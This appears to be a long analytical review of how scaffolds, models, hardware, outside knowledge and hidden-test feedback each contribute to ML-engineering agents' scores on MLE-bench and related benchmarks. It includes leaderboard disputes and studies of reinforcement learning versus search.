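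No experiment has yet varied these conditions while holding the models and scaffolds fixed. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* points out that testing a scaffold on only one benchmark can't separate its general effect from its fit to that benchmark. This limitation applies to ARG's 15-point average gain. A better test would run the same four pairings on DeltaML-Bench and on tasks without a quick score, using a plain scaffold that its designers had tuned for each model. It should also use newer models, since Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 date from 2025.

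## What public leaderboards show and hide

The public MLE-bench leaderboard has more than two dozen entries. Each team chooses its own model, scaffold, machine and time limit, and decides whether to publish the result, so the entries don't form a controlled experiment. Pairs of entries that share a model or a scaffold come closest to one.

### Pairs of similar entries

The medal rates in this table are percentages from OpenAI's leaderboard page. Most of the hardware details come from a GitHub user called timeleft--, who surveyed the teams' code and papers in March 2026 for a complaint about the leaderboard. Jin, Li and colleagues cite the complaint in *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026).

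| What changed | Before | After | Gain | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in AIDE | GPT-4o: 8.6 | o1-preview: 17.1 | +8.5 | Number of runs |
| Scaffold around o1-preview | AIDE: 17.1 | R&D-Agent: 22.4 | +5.3 | GPU, processors, memory, outside knowledge |
| Model in R&D-Agent | o1-preview: 22.4 | GPT-5: 35.1 | +12.7 | Half the time limit; four months between entries |
| Scaffold around DeepSeek R1 | ML-Master: 29.3 | InternAgent: 36.4 | +7.1 | Similar but not identical machines |
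| Scaffold around o3 | R&D-Agent: 30.2 | AIRA-dojo: 31.6 | +1.4 | R&D-Agent also used GPT-4.1; AIRA-dojo had a much faster GPU |
| Version of Famou-Agent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | First: 43.6 | 2.0: 59.6 | +16.0 | Disputed use of hidden test scores |
| Time limit for PiEvolve | 12 hours: 52.0 | 24 hours: 61.3 | +9.3 | Nothing listed |

Every gap except the o3 pair's is at least five times its standard error, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain these gaps. The last column is a harder problem.

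The AIDE pair is the cleanest comparison of models, because OpenAI ran both on the same type of machine. It is good evidence that o1-preview roughly doubled the medal rate in that scaffold. The R&D-Agent pair probably understates what GPT-5 added, since GPT-5 had only half the time. But the team could also have improved the scaffold in the four months between the entries, which would make GPT-5's contribution look larger than it was.

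The switch from AIDE to R&D-Agent shows how unreliable scaffold comparisons can be. About two-thirds of R&D-Agent's 5.3-point gain over AIDE comes from the 22 low-complexity competitions, where the medal rate rose from 35.9% to 48.2%. But AIDE itself reached 45.9% on those competitions when Toledo and colleagues reran it in a newer environment. Using that figure in AIDE's overall score, with its other results unchanged, shrinks R&D-Agent's lead to about 2.4 points. R&D-Agent did not have the fast GPU used in the rerun, so the rerun doesn't prove that its lead came from the environment, but it does make the lead hard to credit to the scaffold.

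The first three rows form a path from GPT-4o in AIDE to GPT-5 in R&D-Agent. The medal rate rises by 26.5 points along this path, 21.2 from the two model changes and 5.3 from the scaffold change. The model changes make up 80% of the gain in this order, but the leaderboard has no entry for GPT-4o in R&D-Agent or GPT-5 in AIDE, so we can't check whether another order would divide the credit differently, as it did in DeltaML-Bench. Four other entries all use Gemini 2.5 Pro and range from 38.7% to 59.6%, which suggests that the scaffold can matter more than it does on this path.

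These pairs show that the score doesn't depend on the model alone, but they don't measure how much of the overall rise came from the scaffold. They probably also exaggerate typical scaffold gains, because a team with a new scaffold can see the score it has to beat and keep adjusting until it succeeds, while a scaffold that does no better than AIDE may never appear on the leaderboard.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* compares some of these scaffolds under matched conditions. The researchers ran MLEvolve and three other published scaffolds on 30 MLE-bench competitions with the same open-weight model (GLM 5.2), GPU and 24-hour limit. The best of the four won medals in 47.1% of attempts, while a simple agent, consisting of a single coding session with a few basic tools, won them in 62.5%. The researchers may have tuned their own agent more carefully than the others, although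 they fixed bugs in each published scaffold. Still, a scaffold's high leaderboard rank with one model doesn't guarantee that it will beat a simple agent when both use a different model.

### How seeing the hidden score inflates results

A scaffold that uses the real grader during its search defeats the purpose of a hidden test.

A scaffold can raise its score even if the grader reports only whether a program earns a medal. Suppose a run produces ten candidate programs, each with an independent 10% chance of being good enough for a medal. A scaffold that picks one at random wins a medal 10% of the time, and one that picks by a decent validation score does somewhat better. A scaffold that stops as soon as the grader reports a medal wins about 65% of the time. This turns a best-of-k score into a pass@k score, because the scaffold succeeds whenever any of the ten programs is good enough.

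A scaffold can also use the hidden score to decide which programs to develop further. When Toledo and colleagues tested this, medal rates rose by 9 to 17 percentage points, mostly because the scaffold chose better final programs.

Some of the improvement may not be real. If a test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions whose answers are coin flips, no skill is possible. A developer could still get about 65% of the answers right by submitting 500 sets of random guesses, reversing each set that scores below 50%, and taking a majority vote on every question. The vote would get only 50% on new questions. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) experiments with an attack of this type, adapted from work by Blum and Hardt. It notes that a leaderboard showing only the best score so far gives new information only when someone sets a record. A scaffold that sees every candidate's score receives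 much more information.

Kaggle guards against overfitting to the leaderboard by splitting the test data. Competitors see scores on one part during the competition and on the other part only at the end. MLE-bench has no such barrier for developers, who prepare the test labels and run the grader on their own machines. Even a team whose agent never sees a test score can grade finished runs, adjust the scaffold and try again. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes a similar case in the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition. By 2024, the prize's organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

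### The dispute over test-set feedback

In February 2026, hundredwz submitted three runs of LoongFlow, an evolutionary scaffold, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which averaged 62.7% (*Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, 2026). A user called AtrixTang objected that LoongFlow graded every candidate against the hidden answers and used the score to guide its evolution. AtrixTang called this a form of data leakage, said the team had acknowledged the practice earlier, and asked for a separate leaderboard for such entries.

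Another user, JunnHuo, replied that nobody could tell whether teams with private code were doing the same, and suggested labels for open code and for test-set feedback. The LoongFlow team had not answered the objection in that discussion when a maintainer, joe-needham, accepted the entry on February 20. The maintainer noted that the rules did not require teams to publish their code or full methods.

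A startup called Disarray had submitted an even higher score, 77.8%, using a combination of four models. According to timeleft--, Disarray reported using test-set feedback but published no code showing how. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Team Reclaimed the Top Spot*, an article favorable to Disarray's competitor Baidu, describes the feedback as binary and says that the agent also used external data. It adds that Disarray achieved zero error on GPS tasks, which looks suspicious.

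Known flaws in the tasks can't explain most of Disarray's 16.4-point lead over MLEvolve. OpenAI's list of known problems includes a smartphone positioning task whose public files make a perfect score trivial, and three tasks with similar flaws, on gesture recognition, kidney images and requests for free pizza. Together, these four tasks are worth at most 5.3 points.

By March 23, the maintainers had moved Disarray and LoongFlow to a separate table. On that day, timeleft-- argued that they had applied the rule inconsistently and made two allegations about entries still in the main table:

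- Baidu's Famou-Agent had three entries there, including the new leader at 64.4%. All three linked to the same public code, and timeleft-- said that its only MLE-bench evaluator used the hidden test score, plus a bonus for medals, to guide the search.
- KAPSO, which the company Leeroo entered at 50.7%, stopped when the grader reported a medal. Its developers had disclosed this in their paper.

The Famou-Agent team had previously said that its feedback came only from separate validation data. Machine Heart likewise reports that the 64.4% score involved no private feedback. The timeleft-- complaint says in response that the team emptied the code repository on March 15 and published no new code to support its statement. A developer of another agent later noted that the linked code appeared to belong to the first version of Famou-Agent rather than the one that took first place. If so, the code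 is evidence about the 43.6% entry but can't show how the team got the later scores. The 16-point gain between versions is then hard to interpret, since feedback from the hidden test might have raised either score.

The complaint also identified a bad incentive, since a team could lose its place for disclosing that it used feedback but was presumed not to have used it if it disclosed nothing. Of the 28 entries in the main table, timeleft-- found a complete public implementation for only 15.

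### A top score that nobody could explain

Outsiders can learn little from a score, even when a team answers questions, as the discussion of one more entry shows. In *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, BenMyoung submitted Cobra, an agent from the company Dalpha, with a score that would have taken first place. BenMyoung said Cobra chose its submissions by internal validation and never used web search.

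A user called pjwb-hue noticed an unusual result by the agent Cobra on AI4Code, a competition to put the shuffled cells of a programming notebook back in order. Cobra scored between 0.855 and 0.861, above the 0.853 required for bronze, while the best of 190 results from other agents was 0.836. BenMyoung attributed Cobra's result to how it recovers when progress stalls, for example by redesigning its validation or starting a fresh agent, and later published some of the code Cobra had written.

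Another user, snl3576, read that code and found that Cobra checked the format of its submissions with a command that also produces the full test score, instead of the official tool, which hides the score. BenMyoung replied that the scaffold discarded the score and told the agent only whether the file was valid. The published code is consistent with this reply, but outsiders could not confirm it because part of the relevant software remained private.

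pjwb-hue compared Cobra's AI4Code solution with the winning human one from 2022 and found six design choices in common, including predicting each cell's relative position and reading the entire notebook at once. The user did not accuse Dalpha of anything improper, and pointed out that a language model could have learned the approach from public Kaggle posts. The gain could therefore have come from better search, the model's memory, competition-specific help from the scaffold, or some combination. A log of the run would help distinguish these explanations, but Dalpha had said it did not plan to publish one.

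### The pause and what followed

The maintainers paused submissions on April 24, 2026. In October, Jin and colleagues still described the leaderboard as paused to ensure fair and comparable results. OpenAI had already postponed fixing the leaking tasks until a second version of the benchmark, because changing the tasks would invalidate existing entries.

Teams have continued to report scores in their own papers and websites. The 65.3% score on the project page *MLEvolve (2026)*, for example, dates from June. Some papers, such as *ScienceFlow*, still compare their results with the old leaderboard. *Praxist* (2026) compares only systems that its researchers ran on their own machines, because the official entries follow different conventions for runs.

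Leaderboard scores can be harder to compare than they look when no maintainer checks them. In May 2026, warlockee's *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* reported medals in 20 of 22 competitions from a single run. But the results leave out the New York taxi competition, where the grader gave no medal, and include Spaceship Titanic, which isn't on OpenAI's Lite list. On the official 22, the same results give 19 medals, or 86.4%. warlockee attributes the missing taxi medal to a grader that reversed the scores. If so, the true figure could be higher, but substituting another competition doesn't solve the problem.

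*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) counts the best medal recorded for each Lite task at any point in a research campaign. The paper states this definition and also states that some of its later "confirmations" only regrade an existing file of predictions. Its medal count shouldn't be compared directly with a medal rate per attempt, because that rate measures single runs rather than a whole campaign.

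### Hardware, time and outside knowledge

OpenAI only asks teams to report any departure from its standard machine and time limit. According to timeleft--, the machines ranged from one V100, an older chip, to two H100s with up to seven times the computing power. Time limits ranged from 12 to 36 hours.

The effect of hardware is hard to estimate from the leaderboard. With o3, R&D-Agent on a V100 scored about the same as Toledo and colleagues' AIRA-dojo on an H200. This could mean that the faster chip hardly mattered, or that R&D-Agent is a better scaffold and made up for its slower chip.

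More running time can clearly raise scores. PiEvolve gained 9.3 points from 12 extra hours, more than the gap between the two DeepSeek R1 scaffolds. GPT-4o with AIDE gained far less from a much longer extension in 2024, so newer agents may make better use of extra time. MLEvolve reached 61.3% in 12 hours, while PiEvolve needed 24 hours to reach the same score, so MLEvolve leads by 9.3 points when both have 12 hours. MLEvolve also had a faster GPU and a library of recommended models, so its lead may not come from its search method.

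Other benchmarks enforce limits more strictly. A company that had changed the time limits submitted an apparent top score to Terminal-Bench (2025). The organizers assumed good faith, replaced the score with a footnote until the company resubmitted, and added a checklist for approving entries.

An agent that searches the web while it works can find the winning solution to the competition it is attempting. Some teams block competitions by name, but Jin and colleagues show that this is not enough. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle builds on the first, and one of its gold-medal notebooks reuses code from the first competition's winner. An agent attempting the first competition could therefore find part of the winning solution in that notebook, even if the first competition's name were blocked.

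Legitimate knowledge can also have a large effect. Jin and colleagues collected advice from human solutions to 148 competitions and gave it to an agent working on 12 others. They excluded any source competition that one of the 12 could have influenced. The advice raised the agent's average normalized score by 123.9%, with statistically significant improvements on 11 of the 12 tasks. On an energy forecasting task, every run with the advice beat the best run without it, although none of the related source competitions involved energy. Some of the leaderboard gains that look like the result of better search could therefore come from better advice.

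### Estimating scaffold effects from public results

*Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, attempts a broader estimate using the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). HAL covers 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on tasks such as software repair, web browsing and reproducing scientific results. It typically runs a model in both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for the benchmark, and records the cost. HAL is therefore more informative than the MLE-bench leaderboard, where most scaffolds appear with only one model.

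Gundlach and colleagues start with a regression that predicts accuracy from cost and benchmark:

log-odds of success = benchmark + b × log(cost) + error

The initial fit explains 51.9% of the variation, after adjusting for the number of variables. Adding a separate term for each scaffold improves the fit more than adding a separate term for each model. Adding both, in either order, gives similar results, because the models and scaffolds overlap little in what they explain.

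The largest differences are in cost. In some cases, switching to a specialized scaffold made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so a 100-fold saving equals roughly two years of progress. These cases are extreme, and on some benchmarks specialized scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens.

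The choice of scaffold also changed the ranking of models. On GAIA, the general-assistant benchmark, only about 58% of model pairs kept their order between two scaffolds (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.17). On CORE-Bench Hard, the model rankings under CORE-Agent and Claude Code were negatively correlated. But on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking mostly stayed the same.

These results are good evidence that scaffolds can matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that they matter more than models. The regression holds cost fixed, and cost depends partly on the choice of model. If a stronger model succeeds more often but costs more, the cost term can absorb some of its advantage. The finding therefore applies to performance at a given cost, and it doesn't show that scaffolds contribute more than models to the best achievable score.

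Nobody assigned the scaffolds at random, either. Most appear on only one benchmark, often the one they were designed for, and the regression's benchmark terms can't correct for that. Claude Code appears with Claude models, so its excellent results on CORE-Bench could come from the scaffold, the models, or training the two to work together. The regression also estimates a single effect for each scaffold, although the authors find that the same scaffold helps some models and harms others.

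Finally, the size of the effects depends on the baseline, HAL's general-purpose scaffold, which has the model write Python code for every action. The specialized scaffolds could look worse beside a stronger baseline, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they would look even better beside one without tools. The researchers call their study a first pass, and its benchmarks don't include day-long searches like those in MLE-bench, so its estimates shouldn't be applied to MLE-bench's medal rate.

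### Columns that would make entries comparable

OpenAI has added a disclosure statement for new submissions. The version in warlockee's submission says that the scaffold does not expose signals from the hidden test set to the agent during its runs. This addresses the main complaint, but it leaves out knowledge libraries, the choice among finished runs, and developers who tune a scaffold on the same tasks. AtrixTang's proposal for a separate leaderboard has a similar weakness, because someone still has to decide which entries belong on it. A better approach is to extend the single table with more columns that timeleft-- suggested. To cover the problems above, it would need at least these:

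| Column | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact version and reasoning setting of every model, including helpers |
| Scaffold | Version of the code, and any settings specific to a competition |
| Hardware and time | GPU, processors, memory, time limit and time used |
| Cost | Tokens and money, including failed runs |
| Outside knowledge | Web access and libraries, and how the team excluded solutions to the test competitions |
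| Hidden-score feedback | None, file validity, medals or full scores; whether it affected search, stopping or selection |
| Tuning | How often the developers graded earlier versions on the same tasks |
| Runs | Number started, number reported and how the team chose them |
| Tasks | Benchmark version, omitted competitions and known leaks |
| Evidence | Links to code, logs and results for each competition |

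Even if every column were filled in, no statistical adjustment could reliably isolate the scaffold's effect from about 30 entries that differ in ten ways. It would help more if each team also tested its model in a fixed, simple scaffold, on the same machine and with the same time limit, and reported both scores. The difference would estimate what the team's scaffold adds for that model, as long as both runs had the same outside knowledge and neither had access to the hidden scores. Three baseline runs on all 75 competitions would take up to 5,400 GPU-hours, but three on the Lite set would take at most 1,584.

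## Separating reasoning inside the model from search outside it

A simple scaffold removes external search from a test, but the model can still search on its own. A reasoning model tries and abandons ideas within a single answer. A coding agent runs one experiment after another and decides when to start over. When a new model does well with little scaffolding, it may need less search than older models did, or it may be doing the search that a scaffold used to direct.

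### Who directs the search

Two questions sort most cases: who decides what to try next, and who chooses the winner?

| Case | Who decides what to try next | Who chooses the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, one answer | Model | Model |
| Coding agent in a simple loop | Model | Model |
| AIDE | Fixed code picks the program to extend; the model picks the change | Fixed code, by validation score |
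| Several independent runs | Each run directs itself; the evaluator sets the number of runs | The evaluator's selector |
| Parallel sampling behind one call | Each sample directs itself; the provider sets the number of samples | The provider's selector |

The coding agent is the hardest to classify because its exploration spans many model calls, with real experiments in between, as in external search, but the model directs it. The scaffold in *MLExpert* stores candidate programs in a tree, much as AIDE does, but the model chooses the next branch and picks the final submission through a tool call. Model-directed search is a useful name for this middle case.

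A scaffold that doesn't direct the search can still contribute a lot by running the code and returning the result, which internal reasoning cannot replace. In the study of components on Kaggle tasks, repeated rounds of running and revising had by far the largest effect. Answering the two questions shows whether the model or the scaffold controlled the search, but only an experiment can measure how many points each added.

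Parallel sampling behind a single call counts as external search under both questions, but a customer sees only one request and one answer and can't distinguish it from long internal reasoning. An evaluator can therefore test only the service as a whole. With an open-weight model, evaluators can run the weights themselves and know that no hidden step is selecting among the answers.

### Varying reasoning effort

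One way to isolate the effect of internal reasoning is to run the model in a bare loop and change only its reasoning setting. The test could then be repeated in AIDE, where extra reasoning should help less if internal reasoning and scaffold search substitute for each other. The same design could show whether the operators that Toledo and colleagues wrote helped mainly by making the model reason more.

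There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on machine learning engineering. The nearest result comes from CORE-Bench, where the reasoning setting made little difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy in Codex CLI. But accuracy was above 92% at every setting, so there was little room to improve.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports the complementary experiment, run at the UK AI Security Institute. The experiment held reasoning effort high, with up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, and varied how long the agent could keep going, with limits of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked in the same simple loop. Larger budgets helped substantially on Terminal-Bench and on two tests of advanced mathematics and expert knowledge, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large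 budgets. Since the loop had no search policy, this is good evidence that newer models direct long searches better, though none of the benchmarks tests machine learning engineering.

The experiment also varied whether the model or the grader selected the final answer. In one condition, the model could submit up to 999 answers but never learned whether any was correct, so it had to judge which was right. In the other, the grader reported whether each answer was correct and ended the attempt at the first success. This feedback mattered most on the expert-knowledge test and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems. Scores from the second condition include help from the grader that a user would not normally have.

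*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of turns that a 30-billion-parameter model could take in a ReAct loop on MLE-bench Lite. The model's medal rate rose as the limit increased to 30 turns, then fell at higher limits. By 30 turns, the record of the run often exceeded the model's context window, and after the scaffold deleted older messages, the agent tended to repeat itself. An external search tree has an advantage here because it keeps every program and shows the model only the ones it needs.

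### One long attempt or many short ones

A second design compares one long attempt with several short ones that together use the same total budget. The model directs all the exploration in the long attempt, while in the short ones the evaluator forces fresh starts and a selector chooses among the results.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares longer runs with repeated runs on a machine learning task in which agents label the nodes of a network. Agents using Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, averaged 52.0 points out of 100 after six hours and only 52.7 after twelve. The better of two six-hour runs scored higher than one twelve-hour run.

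We can estimate the gain from choosing the better of two six-hour runs. The higher of two draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. Twelve-hour runs had a standard deviation of 11.8 points. If six-hour runs vary as much, the better of two would score about 58.7 on average. Even a selector that achieved a tenth of this gain would match the single long run. The agents in this experiment could call the real scorer, so choosing the better run was easier than on Kaggle tasks.

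The result doesn't hold everywhere. In DeltaML-Bench, one twelve-hour run of GPT-5 with ARG did as well as two six-hour runs with a perfect selector. *SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write control programs for robots, finds that whether to split a fixed budget depends on how long the model takes to reach its first success. With three times the budget, running several full-length sessions helped every model. That comparison doesn't quite match budgets, because each restart had its own submission allowance and the runs could use different numbers of tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues divided fixed token budgets in different ways, parallel attempts helped most on questions that need no tools and least on tasks where work builds up in files, as it does in machine learning engineering.

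These findings are compatible if the effect of splitting the budget depends on when a run stops improving. Splitting helps when runs level off long before the limit, and hurts when an agent needs most of the available time to get anything working. An evaluator should therefore plot the score over time before deciding how to divide the budget.

Wang and colleagues also let agents share notes, so the gain from communication can be measured separately from the gain from selecting the best of several agents. On the network task, a single agent averaged 52.1 points, the best of ten independent agents averaged 69.1, and a team of ten with a shared forum averaged 79.0. Selection therefore added 17.0 points and communication another 9.9. These teams had no leader, and teams in which one agent assigned the work generally did worse.

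A large enough external search can sometimes replace a stronger model. At equal cost, teams of a 27-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were high on average but varied little between runs, so running it repeatedly helped little. All of these tasks had a scorer that could verify every attempt, which makes external search look better than it would with a selector that sometimes picks the wrong attempt.

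### Training a model, then changing its scaffold

The third approach is to train the model and then test it in scaffolds not used in training, ideally including a minimal one. If a gain persists in these scaffolds, it must be in the model's weights.

Most of these studies use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes its high-scoring behavior more likely. This is slow for machine learning engineering because every attempt involves training other models. To speed it up, Zhou and colleagues at Meta built SandMLE, which generates small tasks modeled on real competitions. It turned 60 original tasks into 848 training tasks with 50 to 200 data samples each. The average time to run a program fell from 196 seconds to 14. The researchers trained three Qwen3 models in a ReAct loop and also tested two of them in other scaffolds. The table gives medal rates on MLE-bench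 Lite, in percent. AIRA is the scaffold from Toledo and colleagues.

| Scaffold | 14B, before | 14B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (used in training) | 18.2 | 22.7 | 13.6 | 27.3 |
| AIDE | 27.3 | 31.8 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| AIRA | 9.1 | 22.7 | 18.2 | 27.3 |

Across the six pairings, medals rose from 22 to 32 out of a possible 132, which suggests a real gain that carries over to other scaffolds. But the result for any one pairing is weak evidence, because a single task changes the medal rate by 4.5 percentage points and each rate appears to come from a single run. The paper's claim that training beat the original model in every scaffold is also too strong, since the 30B model won no extra medals with AIDE.

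Training may have helped less in AIDE because AIDE already repairs broken programs. In ReAct, training raised the 30B model's rate of valid submissions from 68% to 100%, but in AIDE the rate was 95.5% before training. The gains with AIDE were also small on 62 tasks from MLE-Dojo, another Kaggle benchmark. More valid submissions can't explain all the gains from training, because the 14B model's submissions in AIRA were all valid before training and it still won three more medals afterwards.

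Training by imitation transferred less well. Zhou and colleagues also trained the models on recorded runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cut the 30B model's rate of valid submissions in MLE-Dojo's own scaffold from 71.0% to 17.7%. The model had apparently learned habits that worked only in the scaffold Claude had used.

*MLExpert* provides stronger evidence that a gain from training can carry over between scaffolds. It trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and ran it three times on MLE-bench Lite. Training raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7% in the paper's own scaffold and from 42.4% to 69.7% in Claude Code. The two gains differ by 7.6 points, about one standard error, so the true gains could easily be equal. Neither scaffold has an outer search policy, so the improvement must come from how the model directs its own work.

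Imitation worked much better here. Training on recorded runs of general coding and tool use raised the medal rate to 47.0%, and training on runs of machine learning and scientific tasks raised it to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning added the last 10.6 points. It rewarded each stretch of work between two experiment results, from −1 for a program that crashed to about 2 for a gold medal, so the model could learn before a 12-hour run had ended. Two standard reinforcement learning methods that used only the result of the whole run scored 56.1% and 60.6%, no better than imitation alone.

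In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a Qwen model with only 3 billion parameters on 12 MLE-bench tasks. On 9 of them, it beat GPT-4o in all three scaffolds that Chan and colleagues tested. The paper also reports 8 wins out of 12 against a group of larger models in AIDE, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the scores in its table show only 7.

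This doesn't show that a small model became a better engineer in general, because Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy on each task. Training took one to three days on eight GPUs, or 192 to 576 GPU-hours. They rewarded each valid program with its score from the benchmark's grader. At the end, the model wrote 128 programs, and they kept the one that scored highest on the same grader. The prompted models had no access to that grader and mostly had 24 hours on one GPU.

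Training updates determined what to try next, and the true grader's scores determined the winner. The training run was itself a search on the test task that stored its progress in the model's weights instead of in a tree. Ordinary training was biased toward fast programs because they return more results per hour, and on one task it settled on a simple linear model that ran in under a second. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each update by the program's running time.

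Even with these advantages, the small model averaged a log loss of 0.404 on Spooky Author. That beat every prompted model in the comparison and the median human entry, but fell far short of bronze.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If a trained model solves in one attempt a problem that the original model solved once in a hundred attempts, training has replaced repeated sampling. In 2025, Yue and colleagues began a debate about whether training does more than this. They tested models on problems with checkable answers and found that trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the original models had overtaken them by 256 attempts (pass@256). They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but does not add new abilities.

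*When PASS@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) summarizes the replies. Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k is the wrong measure and that training increases the share of answers with valid reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that longer training on more varied problems does extend a model's abilities. Wu and colleagues are closer to Yue and describe training as a cautious reweighting of answers the original model already gives.

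Most of the published crossings that Yang re-examined did not hold up statistically. Yang then ran a cleaner test with 1,060 new math competition problems, 128 attempts at each, and a limit of about 32,000 tokens per answer. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their original model. One of them, DeepScaleR, fell behind somewhere between 11 and 61 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss.

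According to the published totals, training both added and removed solutions. DeepScaleR, the trained model, solved about 12 problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts, but failed every time on 33 that the original had solved at least once. On those 33, it usually stopped normally and often repeated the same wrong answer. Training can also have opposite effects on problems that look equally hard. The original model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while a second trained model, ProRL, solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

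Yang also trained five versions of one small model and tested them on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest. The four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and stayed behind, although only one of these crossings met Yang's strictest standard. The fifth, trained to imitate worked solutions, stayed ahead throughout. This makes sense because worked solutions give the model outside information, while in reinforcement learning it learns only from its own attempts. At 4,096 attempts, the four versions trailed by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000, while one of them had gained 23 percentage points at pass@1.

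The narrowing also depends on the training method. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on several rewordings of each question to keep their answers varied. This raised average pass@32 by roughly 3 to 5 percent on mathematics and science tests.

Studies of agents have found the reverse. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of interactions allowed in each. For agents that use tools, the RL-trained model's lead over the original grew with more attempts. Imitation training on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, the opposite of Yang's result in mathematics. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) allowed eight attempts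 and varied only the number of interactions. Trained agents had an advantage only when they were allowed many interactions.

The length of the tasks may explain the difference. Suppose a task requires ten correct decisions in a row, and the original model gets each one right half the time. It succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training raises the rate for each decision to 80%, the model succeeds in 11% of attempts. The original model would need about 116 attempts to have the same chance of at least one success. It could produce the solution, but finding it by sampling would be impractical if each attempt took a day on a GPU.

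The same is true of most machine learning engineering. At 24 hours per attempt, even the early crossing for DeepScaleR, at 11 to 61 attempts, would take 264 to 1,464 GPU-hours on one competition. When attempts use that much compute, a large gain at pass@1 matters much more than a small loss at high k. There is also a little direct evidence that training can do more than raise the average. In experiments by Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, the best of 128 programs was poor on many tasks at first and improved a great deal during training. But that training used the test task's own grader, so the results don't show how a model would do on a new competition.

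### Search that moves into the weights

*MLExpert* shows how a model can learn to search from other models' runs. The researchers collected long runs by stronger models, mainly GLM-5.2, and discarded those that never reached a decent leaderboard position. If a run got worse after its best submission, they cut most of what followed, so the model learned from searches with many of the wasted steps removed. Reinforcement learning then improved the model's own searches. In a competition to identify birds from recordings, the imitation-trained version and the final version began with similar solutions. The imitation-trained version improved from 0.60 to 0.88 (1.0 is perfect), and the final version from 0.58 to 0.964. This is one example, chosen by the researchers, but the final version's advantage in it clearly came from what it did after the first draft.

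A measured scaffold effect therefore holds only for the version of the model that was tested. Before SandMLE training, the 30B model did equally well in ReAct and AIDE. Afterwards, it scored almost 14 points higher in ReAct. MLExpert's original model scored 4.5 points higher in Claude Code than in the researchers' scaffold, while the trained model scored 3.0 points lower. With so few tasks and runs, these changes could be partly noise. But developers can train on the records of any search that works, so a scaffold's advantage may disappear in the next model even if the scaffold stays the same.

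Some of what a scaffold does can't move into the model's weights. The scaffold has to run the code, and someone has to tell the agent what the task is. NeuronFeed's *lilian weng maps harness engineering as path to ai self improvement* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Lilian Weng as expecting models to absorb many scaffold improvements but saying that "the need to specify goals and context will not disappear."

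### When a model writes the scaffold

Credit for gains becomes ambiguous when one model writes a scaffold for another. *MLExpert* gave several models four hours to improve a Python scaffold around GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. The scaffold had to solve AIME mathematics problems with at most ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano per problem. The table gives results on AIME years not used in the search.

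| Scaffold around GPT-4.1-nano | Accuracy (%) | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One plain call | 20.0 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote over five answers | 24.8 | 5.0 |
| Written by MLExpert's original model | 23.3 | 5.7 |
| Written by MLExpert after imitation training only | 38.1 | 3.5 |
| Written by MLExpert | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Written by GLM-5.3 | 48.1 | 9.4 |

The scaffold MLExpert wrote for GPT-4.1-nano added 23.7 points to the score of a single plain call. Extra calls alone don't explain this gain, since a majority vote over five answers added less than 5 points. In a study of GPT-4.1-nano, the whole gain is a scaffold gain, because GPT-4.1-nano's weights never changed. In a study of MLExpert, 20.4 points are a model gain, because the original model's scaffold added only 3.3. Both descriptions are correct, so a report has to state which model it is evaluating. Each scaffold-writing model produced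 only one final scaffold, so the ranking of these models could change if they tried again.

Some evidence suggests that the model that writes the scaffold usually matters less than it did in MLExpert's test. AlphaSignal's *10 Layers of Self-Improving Harness Stack* describes a study in which the choice of model to update a scaffold changed results by at most 3.1 points, while the benefit varied much more with the model that used the scaffold. MLExpert's test began with a single plain call, which left a good model a lot of room to improve the scaffold.

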